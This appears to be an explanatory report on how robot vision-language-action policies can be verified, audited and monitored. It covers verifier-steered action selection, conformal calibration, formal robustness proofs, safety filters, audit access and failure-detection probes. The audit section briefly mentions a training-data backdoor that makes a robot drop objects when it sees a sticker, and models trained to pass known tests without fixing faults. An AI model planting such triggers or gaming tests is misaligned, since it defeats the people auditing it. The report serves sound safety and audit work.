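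In one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, so the failures came from the motion. Choosing among proposed actions raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar steps, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%, while V-GPS succeeded about 15% of the time because its value function overestimated the robot's progress. When the researchers changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, the method still led by more than 17% but succeeded only 45% of the time.

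These results are probably better than a real robot would achieve, because the tests ran in the same simulator that was used to predict outcomes, so the predictions had almost no errors. A real robot would need a learned world model. The method also enforces agreement between text and movement from outside the policy, so a policy whose actions don't depend on its reasoning trace could still pass. If the plan is to pick up the wrong object, the check will favour action sequences that do so.

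In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) use a drawing instead of text. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model marks a path for the gripper as five to ten points on the camera image. Their system, VERITAS, samples five action chunks, projects the gripper positions from each onto the image and executes the chunk that stays closest to the path. Over 1,160 episodes, this raised success by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, outperforming V-GPS in both.

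On four simulated tasks in which the candidates were small variations of a single step, RoboMonkey improved every result, while VERITAS improved some and made others worse. Zhang and Shah attribute this to a mismatch of architectures. That is plausible, because one step barely moves the gripper, so its distance from a path means little. But the comparison doesn't show which method is better at choosing among whole action chunks.

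The drawn path is the easiest of these verifiers to inspect because an auditor can look at it and recompute each distance by hand. An auditor can also easily see what the score leaves out. A flat image has no depth, so a gripper four centimetres short of a shelf can appear in the right place if the error lies along the camera's line of sight. The score also ignores whether the gripper is open, so two candidates that follow the same path get the same score even if one of them drops the cup halfway.

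### What an imperfect verifier can achieve

Suppose 40% of a policy's samples are good, and the verifier passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 samples, 32 of the 40 good ones and 12 of the 60 bad ones pass. A sample that passes therefore has a 32/44, or 72.7%, chance of being good.

Suppose the robot draws five samples, executes the first that passes the verifier, and stops if none does. Each sample fails to pass with a probability of 0.56, so all five fail in 0.56⁵, or 5.5%, of cases. A sample that passes is good with a probability of 0.727, so the robot succeeds in 0.945 × 0.727, or about 69%, of cases. With a perfect verifier, it would succeed whenever at least one sample was good, which is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, of cases.

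| Samples | Success | Wrong action | Robot stops | Success with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 12% | 56% | 40% |
| 5 | 69% | 26% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% | 99% |

Steering raises success from the policy's own 40% to 69%. More samples can't raise it above 72.7%, because the remaining failures are all bad samples that the verifier passed. Extra samples also make the robot stop less often, and it sometimes takes a wrong action instead. In practice, Zhang and Shah found little benefit beyond eight samples.

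The invented pass rates are fairly realistic. When FOREWARN judged single plans for the cup and the bag, it passed 76% of the good plans and 11% of the bad ones. With changed instructions, it passed 73% of the good plans and 22% of the bad ones.

### When every proposal is bad

The calculation assumes that each sample has the same independent chance of being good. Real samples come from the same policy and scene, so they tend to fail together. In an extreme case with the same average, all five samples are good in 40% of scenes and all five are bad in the other 60%. Even a perfect verifier then succeeds in only 40% of scenes, no better than the policy alone. The imperfect verifier wrongly passes at least one of the five samples in 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the bad scenes. The robot therefore does something wrong in about 40% of all scenes, compared with 26% when the samples were independent.

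A verifier that only ranks its candidates does even worse in such scenes, because the robot always executes the best of five bad motions. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation of FOREWARN, which assumes that the policy has proposed at least one suitable plan.

The policy and verifier may also share errors. If a policy often mistakes a yellow basket for a banana, a verifier trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake and pass the samples it should stop. If the verifier passed half of the policy's bad samples instead of a fifth, only 52% of passed samples would be good. Zhang and Shah suspect that RoboMonkey's verifier reinforces the policy's biases because it was trained on actions like the policy's own. FOREWARN's world model was also trained on the policy's own attempts, which helps it recognise common failures, but its training data has no examples of anything the policy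 never did.

An auditor should measure a verifier's error rate on the mistakes made by the policy it supervises, because a low error rate on randomly generated bad actions could be seriously misleading.

### Robots that stop or ask

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) builds on FOREWARN's approach, adding a "none of the above" option so that the verifier can reject every candidate. It calibrates the verifier with conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate.

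Calibration used 80 cases in which a person had marked all the correct options. For each case, the software recorded the lowest probability the verifier gave to any correct option at any stage of the task. The researchers wanted the method to work in 85% of cases, so they set the cutoff at the 12th lowest of the 80 values, which 69 cases reached or exceeded. After calibration, the verifier keeps every option whose probability is at least the cutoff.

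Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and the instruction is "move the cup to a bin". If the verifier gives 0.48 to the left bin, 0.45 to the right bin and 0.07 to "none of the above", both bins remain, so the robot asks which one the user meant. If only one action remains, the robot executes it. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm, and the policy later learns from the correction.

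The raw probabilities were too confident to be useful. If all the sampled motions put a block in the right-hand hole, a vision-language model tends to accept that hole even when the user has asked for the one on the side of their dominant hand. The researchers therefore have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, score the options under each meaning and add up the results:

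P(option) = sum over meanings of P(option | meaning) · P(meaning | instruction)

If the user may be left-handed and no candidate uses the left-hand hole, some of the probability now goes to "none of the above".

In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions for placing a cup, the uncalibrated FOREWARN approach took a wrong action in 40%. The calibrated system did so in 10%, succeeded in 65%, and rightly asked for help in 25%. After the policy learned from human corrections, success rose to 80%, but wrong actions also rose to 20% because the robot no longer asked for help in any trial. The increase in wrong actions is only two trials, but it is a reason to track them separately from the success rate.

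Yuan and colleagues prove that the set contains all the correct options in at least 85% of cases. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases and that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct. The assumption about predictions is strong, because FOREWARN's world model was right about only 78% of outcomes in its own tests. The 85% is also an average over cases, not a guarantee for any particular one. Stricter targets require more calibration cases, at least 999 for a 99.9% target, and the researchers recalibrate whenever the policy changes.

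Stopping isn't always safe either. A robot that halts while holding a pan over a flame might cause harm. Designers have to provide a safe fallback for each such situation, and a proven safety filter could enforce some limits whichever action the verifier selects.

### Delay

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose an action. In that time, a cup on a table will stay where it is, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour will cover 51 metres. A person's hand could easily enter the workspace after the world model has made its predictions, and the chosen description would not include it.

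Other systems are faster. RoboMonkey checks 16 candidates in about 650 milliseconds, and *Do What You Say* reports 347 milliseconds for ten. VERITAS scores its candidates in less than a millisecond because it draws the path only once, but the path is then wrong if somebody moves the cup afterwards. The detailed checks that produce the most useful explanations are also the slowest. Wu and colleagues suggest running the slow reasoning only occasionally while a faster controller handles the movement.

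### What the log explains

FOREWARN is useful to auditors mainly because its text descriptions determine which action is chosen. Llama chooses using these descriptions, so an auditor can change "grasps the cup by the handle" to "knocks the cup over", rerun the selection and see whether the choice changes. Editing the reasoning trace inside a VLA often doesn't change its action.

The log also helps locate an error, somewhat as the named quantities in a classical pipeline do. Suppose the robot drops the cup four centimetres short of the shelf. If all six candidates fell short, the policy never proposed a good motion. If the world model predicted that the cup would land on the shelf, the prediction was wrong. If it predicted the fall but the description put the cup on the shelf, the description was wrong. If the description mentioned the fall, Llama chose badly. World models like this one can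 turn their predicted states back into images so that a person can check the prediction, although Llama works from the states themselves.

This explains why the robot chose one proposal over the other five, but not why the policy proposed those six or why the world model predicted that the cup would land safely. The policy is as opaque as before, and the robot's safety now also depends on a verifier that may be larger than the policy and just as hard to interpret. In *Do What You Say*, the verifier is a commercial model on another company's servers, so investigators could have all the policy's weights and still be unable to examine the model that approved the motion.

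Even the readable part, the drawn path and the scores, may be temporary. Zhang and Shah also fine-tuned the policy on successful attempts that the VERITAS verifier had guided. In simulation this raised the policy's own success rate by 9.7 percentage points, and on real robots the data was about as useful as human demonstrations. A developer could then switch the verifier off to save time. The policy would keep the behavior it had learned from the verifier's choices, but its log would no longer contain a path or scores.

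## What can be proved about these networks

A verifier model estimates whether a motion is good. Formal verification proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a network that names objects, the property is usually that the right category scores higher than any other:

f_right(x) − f_other(x) > 0 for every x in X

Here X might contain every point cloud in which no point has moved by more than a millimetre. Nobody can run the network on all of these clouds, so a proof instead derives a lower bound on the difference over the whole set and shows that it is above zero.

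Interpreting a network and verifying it are separate tasks. Verification does not require anyone to know what a feature means, and a complete explanation of one decision does not guarantee anything about the next. Finding PointNet's critical points does both, because it shows which points had no influence on the output and proves that deleting those points would not change it. But the proof does not cover slight movements of all the points, which sensor noise causes.

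### Intervals through a maximum

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval and carries the intervals through each layer. Suppose two points can move a little, so their features in one channel lie in [1, 2] and [1.5, 1.8]. Max-pooling keeps the larger feature, which is at least 1.5, because the second feature never falls below that, and at most 2. If the margin of "mug" over "bowl" is this maximum minus 1.4, it lies in [0.1, 0.6]. The margin is always positive, which proves that "mug" scores higher than "bowl" for every allowed movement of the points.

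Now suppose the movement doubles and the intervals become twice as wide around the same centres, giving [0.5, 2.5] and [1.35, 1.95]. The maximum is then only guaranteed to be at least 1.35, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.05 and the proof fails.

The network may still be right every time. The bound of −0.05 assumes that both features can be at their lowest together, which may be impossible. Suppose the features are 1.5 + 0.5d and 1.65 − 0.15d, where the shift d runs from −2 to 2. These formulas give the two wider intervals, but when one feature falls the other rises, so the larger of the two never drops below 1.61. The margin is then always at least 0.21. The interval method gives the looser bound of −0.05 because it discards the link between the features.

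Better tools bound each feature with linear functions of the input, which keeps some of that link. Exact methods also exist, but verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so their running time can grow exponentially with network size. A verification tool can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer, so a low rate of proofs doesn't mean a high rate of errors.

### Small movements of every point

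3DCertify was the first tool for certifying the robustness of point cloud models. In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) tested it on PointNet without its alignment networks, using 100 objects from ModelNet40. Most experiments used only 64 points per object.

Rotation is a fairly easy case because one angle determines where every point goes. The researchers divided the range of angles into two-degree pieces and proved each piece separately. For rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction around the vertical axis, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of the objects that the network had classified correctly, compared with 54.3% for plain intervals. For rotations of up to five degrees around all three axes, it certified 58.7%, while plain intervals certified none. Larger angles around three axes take a lot of computation because the total number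 of pieces is the product of the numbers for each axis.

Sensor noise is harder to cover because each point can move independently. Lorenz and colleagues let every coordinate change by up to 0.01, with the object scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. For a cup that fits a sphere of radius six centimetres, this is 0.6 millimetres, less than the error of many depth cameras. When the network was trained in the ordinary way, 3DCertify could not certify any object. When it was trained with a method that keeps the intervals narrow, 3DCertify certified 91.4%, but the network's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. A developer who wants proofs should plan for them before training, because an auditor may be unable to prove anything useful about the finished network.

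Max-pooling causes much of the difficulty. When the whole range of rotations up to three degrees was proved at once, the share of inputs certified fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. With more points, each maximum has more candidates, and its simplest upper bound is the highest value any of them could reach.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, tightened this bound with a tool called MaxLin. Let x₁ be the feature with the highest upper limit u₁, let l₁ be its lower limit, and let u₂ be the next-highest upper limit. Unless x₁ is certain to be the largest, MaxLin uses

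max ≤ u₂ + (x₁ − l₁) · (u₁ − u₂) / (u₁ − l₁)

For the intervals [1, 2] and [1.5, 1.8], this gives the upper bound 1.8 + 0.2 · (x₁ − 1). When x₁ is 1, the maximum is at most 1.8, whereas the interval method still gives a bound of 2.

On ordinarily trained PointNets with shifts of up to 0.005, MaxLin certified 47.7% of cases with 64 points, compared with 40.7% for 3DCertify, and was up to 2.6 times faster. With 256 points, both certified only 4.5%.

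Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) had meanwhile extended verification to the full PointNet with a tool called 3DVerifier. The alignment network computes a matrix from the cloud and then multiplies the cloud by it, so both factors change when the points move. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

xy ≥ l_y · x + l_x · y − l_x · l_y

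which is a linear lower bound on the product. The researchers derive an upper bound in a similar way.

Their full PointNet had 645,425 weights. They searched for the largest shift they could prove harmless by testing one size after another. Each test took about 24 seconds with 64 points. A nine-layer version with 1,024 points took about two minutes per test.

3DVerifier also compares proofs with attacks, deliberate searches for a small change that causes an error. For a nine-layer PointNet without alignment, it proved the answer stable up to an average shift of 0.0051, while one attack needed an average shift of 0.0201 to succeed. Neither method settles whether the network can fail for shifts between those sizes.

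### Large changes to a few points

A reflection can displace a single measurement by metres, far beyond the shifts above. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, describe a wrapper for this kind of fault that works around any classifier:

1. A hash function, which turns a point's coordinates into a seemingly random number, assigns each point to one of 400 groups.
2. The classifier labels each group separately.
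3. The label with the most votes becomes the answer.

Suppose that 250 groups vote for "mug" and 100 for "bowl", and that ties go to "mug". Adding or deleting a point affects only one group, so it can shrink the lead of 150 by at most two votes. The answer therefore survives any 75 additions or deletions. Moving a point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so the answer survives any 37 moves. In general, the number of changes that the vote can tolerate is

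t = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2τ

rounded down, where τ is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for moves.

On ModelNet40 objects with 10,000 points, the wrapped classifier was provably right for 79% of test objects even if someone changed 50 points arbitrarily. Without the wrapper, changing one point could reduce accuracy substantially. The best results required training the classifier on groups of 25 scattered points, because these look very different from a whole object. The wrapper doesn't need the classifier's weights, so a customer could put it around a classifier that runs on another company's servers.

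PointCert does not protect against ordinary noise. If every point moves by a tenth of a millimetre, all 10,000 have changed, and the hash function may send each of them to a different group. Real scans combine small movements of all the points, which 3DCertify covers, with larger movements of a few, which PointCert covers, but neither method covers both at once.

All these certificates also show only that the network's answer stays the same near a particular recorded point cloud. They don't cover a cup that nobody has scanned. A provably stable answer can still be wrong, so the researchers had to count only objects whose true category they knew.

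### What tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved a good deal since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs them on shared problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 results list 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

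The success rate depends on the choice of problems, and the table shows how far some of them are from a robot controller.

| Network | Weights | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 measurements, such as those of position and speed |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 numbers that stand for a sentence |
| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values, each by 1/255 |
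| Classifier for indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The camera's position, by about 0.01 mm, or its angle |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Between one pixel and all of them |

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe takes a point cloud as input. The indoor problem comes closest because its developers rendered the images from dense point clouds, but the network receives only the images. The tool NNV now handles graph neural networks, a family that includes DGCNN. But in DGCNN, a small movement can change which points exchange information, so a proof would have to cover every possible choice of neighbours.

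Tools can handle transformers, but the transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their developers simplified them to make proofs easier. In the sentence problem, tools verify only a small classifier, not the language model that produced its input. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal called ZonoGPT for large GPT models, so these limits may not last.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Some of these answers came from simple output bugs. Still, an auditor should prefer a proof that a second, simpler program can check. The organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

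### Why a VLA is out of reach

OpenVLA has seven billion weights, about 50 times as many as VGG16 and 90,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the table. Attention also makes it harder to verify, because every layer multiplies queries by keys and match scores by values. These are products of two uncertain quantities, like those in PointNet's alignment network, and each approximation of them widens the bounds passed to the next layer.

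The way a VLA generates motion also makes proofs harder. OpenVLA outputs one token per motor value and feeds each token back in before choosing the next. If the bounds left two possible tokens for each of seven values, the proof would have to cover 128 combinations for a single time step. An action expert that refines a motion in ten steps runs the same layers ten times, and any looseness in the bounds carries over from each step to the next. The proof also has to cover the whole range of the starting noise, which is another input.

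Even a proof about one action chunk would guarantee little about a whole task. After the robot moves, its cameras record new images, which depend on exactly where it went. If the uncertainty about the gripper's position starts at one millimetre and grows by 30% with every chunk, it reaches 14 millimetres after 10 chunks and 19 centimetres after 20. By then, the bound is too loose to establish whether the gripper is at the shelf or the floor. Real controllers correct many of their errors as they go, but a proof about the whole task would have to show that these corrections keep the uncertainty small.

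Researchers can prove that a controller is stable or safe when the system is very small. One competition problem concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor whose networks have 275 weights in total. Another is to determine whether a controller stays safe starting from any state that meets a certain condition, in tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 instances. These proofs need equations for how the system moves, and a proof about a VLA would also need equations for what its cameras record. A problem about steering an aircraft on a taxiway uses a second network in place of the camera equations, which generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof then holds only for images that this network can generate, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at sunset.

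Even with unlimited computing power, a proof needs a formal statement of what it is supposed to establish. For the aircraft problem in the table, engineers can write rules in terms of measured distances, angles and speeds. But nobody can write down which combinations of 150,528 pixel values show "the right cup", or which motions are "safe" around a toddler. Researchers could state precisely that changing each pixel by 1/255 must not move the gripper by more than a centimetre, but a robot that always reached for the wrong cup could satisfy that property.

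### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Engineers cannot prove properties of the whole network, so they prove properties of the components around it. For example, if a language model writes a plan as a list of steps, software can check the list against fixed rules.

Temporal logic is a common language for such rules. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two rules for the cup might be

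(not release) until above_shelf

always (holding_knife → not near_person)

The software steps through the plan and tracks which conditions each step makes true. The first rule fails at the third step of the plan "grasp, lift, release" because above_shelf is still false. It holds for "grasp, lift, move to shelf, release". The check does not depend on how the language model produced the plan, so it works equally well if nobody understands the model.

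In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to teams of robots, using fixed checks instead of temporal-logic formulas. A language model or another program can propose an assignment or a repair, but the software accepts it only if it passes checks on task order, the robot's abilities, remaining energy, timing, shared resources and the limits of the repair. The researchers prove that any accepted change satisfies all the checked constraints.

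The proof by Tang and colleagues assumes that the records are conservative. For example, a battery must hold at least as much energy as recorded, and the list of reserved workstations must be complete. They say that they do not claim physical safety.

Even if a plan satisfies the rule about releasing only above the shelf, the cup can still fall if the detector reports above_shelf when the gripper is four centimetres short. The check is also reliable only if each skill does what its name suggests. For a VLA that writes its next subtask, software could check the text in the same way, but the proof would not cover the motion that follows.

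### Limiting the motion whatever the policy asks

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a limit. Some limits, such as a maximum speed, are trivial to enforce. Distance limits take more care because a fast-moving arm cannot stop instantly.

One standard technique is the control barrier function. Suppose the arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. Let d be the distance and define h = d − 0.5, so that the arm is safe as long as h is not negative. The filter requires

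dh/dt ≥ −k · h

With k = 2 per second, the arm's approach speed may not exceed 2h. At a distance of 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 and the speed limit is 0.4 metres per second. If the policy commands one metre per second, the filter reduces it to 0.4. At 0.5 metres, the speed limit is zero. The inequality guarantees that h never falls below its starting value times e^(−2t). That bound is always above zero, so an arm that starts more than 0.5 metres away stays more than 0.5 metres away.

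This proof holds for any policy, even one that somebody has secretly steered. That makes filters the most practical kind of proof for these robots at present, but the short derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The motors carry out the permitted speed without delay.
- The person stands still. If the person walks towards the arm, the filter needs a bound on walking speed and room for the arm to retreat.
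- The measured distance is right.

The assumption about distance is the weakest. If the sensor overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres, the arm will stop 0.3 metres from the person even though the filter is working as designed. Engineers can subtract the largest possible error from each measurement, but only if they know that error. If the detector misses a person completely, there is no measurement to correct. A filter that used the same cropped point cloud as DP3 would also fail to detect an arm reaching in from outside the box, so it is better to give the filter its own sensor.

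*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs of this kind and recommends using the language model as a slow supervisor. The supervisor changes goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven stability moves the machine. Filters check the supervisor's outputs before they take effect.

Du and Chan also suggest treating the language model's mistakes as a disturbance, like wind pushing on a drone. If the model's output differs from the ideal output by δ, and the controller's command changes by at most L per unit of change in that output, the command is off by at most L · ‖δ‖. A controller that tolerates disturbances of this size would remain stable. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and identify the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

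The template fits small disturbances, such as a target height that is two centimetres too low, better than large ones, such as choosing the wrong shelf. No one has a reliable bound on how often language models make errors of the second kind. Stability would not help much with them either, since the arm would move smoothly to the wrong place.

### Bounds that hold most of the time

Conformal prediction can supply the error bound that a filter needs, if engineers accept a known rate of failure. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy used it in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* to calibrate a verifier model's confidence, but it works for measurements too. Engineers record the sensor's error in n cases where they know the true distance, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with a probability of at least 1 − a, they take the error at position

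(n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 3.2 centimetres, the filter can subtract it from every distance.

The method assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or how the sensor works, so it can also be applied to a network of any size. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include it for this reason. Ladner and colleagues note that it scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

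A bound that holds for 95% of measurements can still fail often on a moving robot. If a camera takes ten measurements a second and 5% of them have errors above the bound, this happens about once every two seconds. Engineers can instead record the largest error in each of 99 complete rollouts and use the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. The bound then covers all the measurements in at least 95% of new rollouts, but it will probably be much wider, and the robot will have to keep a greater distance.

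As with the calibrated verifier, the 95% figure holds only if new rollouts resemble the recorded ones. The filter can make them differ, because a robot that slows down near people records different views, so engineers should run the filter while collecting the calibration data. The 95% is also only an average, so failures can be concentrated in one place. If depth errors are large mainly around glass, most failures may occur in the one household that keeps its glasses on an open shelf.

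## What an audit can establish from tests, records and model access

Engineers can prove that a speed limiter works, but they cannot yet prove much about the vision-language-action (VLA) model whose commands it limits. For the rest, an auditor depends on tests, the robot's records and whatever access to the model the developer grants.

### Three levels of access

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do after a cup falls short of a shelf |
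|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Run the robot again with the shelf moved, the light changed or the command reworded, and count the failures |
| Logs as well | Check which images the robot had and which motion it commanded, and rerun that moment if the same model is still available |
| Weights and training data as well | Copy activations from a successful run, search for bad inputs with gradients, and look for the same mistake in the demonstrations |

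*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls the lowest level of access to a model "black-box access". White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and includes permission to train the model further. "Outside-the-box access" covers information about how the developer built the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results. A developer can share either this information or the weights without sharing the other.

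Their main objection to black-box audits is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If somebody had tampered with a robot's training data so that it drops whatever it is holding when a certain sticker is in view, tests without the sticker would miss the tampering. Developers who know the tests can also train a model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. When a test does find a failure, the auditor often can't trace it to a part of the system.

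With the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently. A single gradient shows how to change all 150,528 values of a camera image to make an error larger. Without the weights, estimating that gradient by changing one value at a time would take 150,528 extra runs. Better methods exist, but Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

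They also argue that activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which a finite number of tests cannot. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Similarly, if a robot's activations did not distinguish children from adults, the robot could not be taking extra care around children. This argument is sound in principle, but a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded in a simple form.

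*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. Black-box results describe how the system behaves and do not depend on its internals, and this kind of access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than that. It also argues that AI systems suit black-box audits because anyone can query them repeatedly. That is true of a chatbot, but robot trials are harder to repeat because someone has to reset the objects after each one, and a failed trial may break them.

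Developers' main objection to stronger access is that auditors might leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose three safeguards:

- The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers and gets back only the results.
- The auditor works at the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and laws punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

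Remote analysis would suit some robot audits well. An auditor could have the server apply the activation-copying test to the failed run and report only the three coordinates where the gripper would have released the cup, which reveal almost nothing about the weights. However, Casper and colleagues warn that some innocent-looking requests would let an auditor reconstruct the model, so somebody would have to settle disputes about what an auditor may ask for. On-site visits cost money, and developers have little reason to pay for them unless a law or a customer requires them.

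Most of the evidence in favour of white-box access comes from image classifiers and language models, and the tools for VLAs are less mature.

### How many trials an auditor needs

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf 300 times without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is about 4.9%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of being wrong can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound is

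p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours, or six weeks of nonstop work for one robot. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. This standard is reasonable, because a robot that handles 50 objects a day would drop one every two days at a failure rate of 1%, and about two a year at 1 in 10,000.

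Published tests on real robots are much smaller than this. Each of FOREWARN's figures, for example, is based on 20 attempts, and even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be 14%. Twenty attempts are enough to compare two methods that differ a lot, but not to certify either.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. If an auditor runs ten trials in each of 30 kitchens, and the robot either succeeds in all ten or fails in all ten, the 300 trials provide only 30 independent results. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5% of kitchens. A simulator can easily run 30,000 trials, but the resulting bound applies to failures in simulation.

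### Why results do not carry over

These numbers would matter less if auditors knew how the controller worked. In a classical pipeline, an engineer can check the calibration matrix at a dozen points in the workspace and infer the error at the points in between, because the same short equation applies everywhere. The result also stays valid after any software update that doesn't change the matrix or the equation.

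An auditor has no such equation for a VLA, so its success in one scene is weak evidence that it will succeed in the next. In LIBERO-Long, π0.5 failed on 25 consecutive layouts, which a dozen well-spaced tests could easily have missed.

Updates are an even bigger problem. Further training can change every weight, and nobody can tell from the changes which behaviours they affect. Strictly speaking, the count of successful trials then goes back to zero, so a developer who released a new version every month would never complete the six-week series. Rerunning the old tests in a simulator is a sensible compromise, but it misses new faults that appear only in scenes outside those tests.

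### Searching for failures

If failures cluster in certain conditions, a search can find them with fewer trials than random testing. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, built a system that searches for such clusters with black-box access only. The name refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system works reliably. The search goes through these steps:

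1. A person lists categories of conditions and the options in each. For an aircraft detector, the categories were time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather, which gave 1,440 combinations.
2. A language model picks one option from each category, based on the results so far.
3. The software turns the combination into an input, runs the detector and records a pass or a failure.
4. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that estimates values together with their uncertainty, updates the predicted risk for each category. It treats options with similar meanings as similar, so a failure in heavy rain can raise the predicted risk for a thunderstorm.
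5. In a fixed share of steps, the software overrides the language model and picks the combination with the highest predicted risk, weighted by how common the conditions are.

The researchers first tried this on a small network that recognised coloured digits. They removed either every 7, every cyan digit or ten random combinations of digit and colour from its training data, which left out 10 of the 100 combinations in each case. A random search would need about 92 tests on average to reach all ten. AutoODD was faster when the missing combinations shared a digit or a colour, since a few failures on cyan digits are a reason to test the other cyan digits. It did much worse when the missing combinations had nothing in common.

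The aircraft detector, AirTrack, was a real system with no planted faults. GPT-4o generated the background scenes, and the software added the recorded tracks of real aircraft. AutoODD found failures faster than a version whose override picked combinations at random, and found many more failures than a version without the override. Martin and colleagues describe the saving in tests as significant but do not quantify it.

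A pattern such as "the detector fails in heavy rain and fog" lets the auditor predict results in untested scenes even though the mechanism remains unknown, but it is still only a hypothesis. The instructions told the language model that results never change and that it must not repeat a combination, so one generated scene represented every rainy evening over a city. A detector that failed in half of such scenes could pass the single test. A failure might also be due to an unrealistic picture.

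The search also can't find a problem outside its categories, so if nobody lists glare, no test will include it. Because the search deliberately looks for failures, the share of failed tests doesn't estimate how often the system fails in use. An auditor would need a separate random sample for that. The experiments didn't include a robot arm. The method should transfer to one, but each test would be a whole rollout instead of a single run of a detector.

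### Alarms while the robot works

Since no realistic number of tests will find every failure in advance, some researchers try to detect failures as they happen. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5's activations to estimate how much of a task remains. The training used only successful runs, with the label

ζ = 1 − t/T

where t is the time so far and T is the length of the run. The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On a new run, the software compares the probe's estimate with the remaining share expected at that time, given the average length μ of a successful run:

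score = estimated ζ − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, and the alarm goes off if that exceeds a threshold.

The detector was tested on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, with its threshold set so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm. It caught 64% of the failures by the end of the run, but only 19% by the halfway point. SAFE, a detector that also learned from failed runs, caught 77% with one type of network and 72% with another. The probe is very fast because the VLA has already computed the activations it uses.

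Elapsed time alone may explain part of this success. The expected share keeps falling as time passes, so a stuck robot's score rises even if the probe's estimate never changes. An alarm based only on unusually long run times would also catch some failures, but the comparison did not include one.

On a real arm, the researchers measured how well the detector separated failed moments from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.66 and 0.92 on five tasks, such as stacking blocks, but 0.26 on pouring coffee beans without spilling them. That is worse than chance, so moments after a spill typically looked more on schedule than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the activations. A robot can also spill beans without falling behind schedule.

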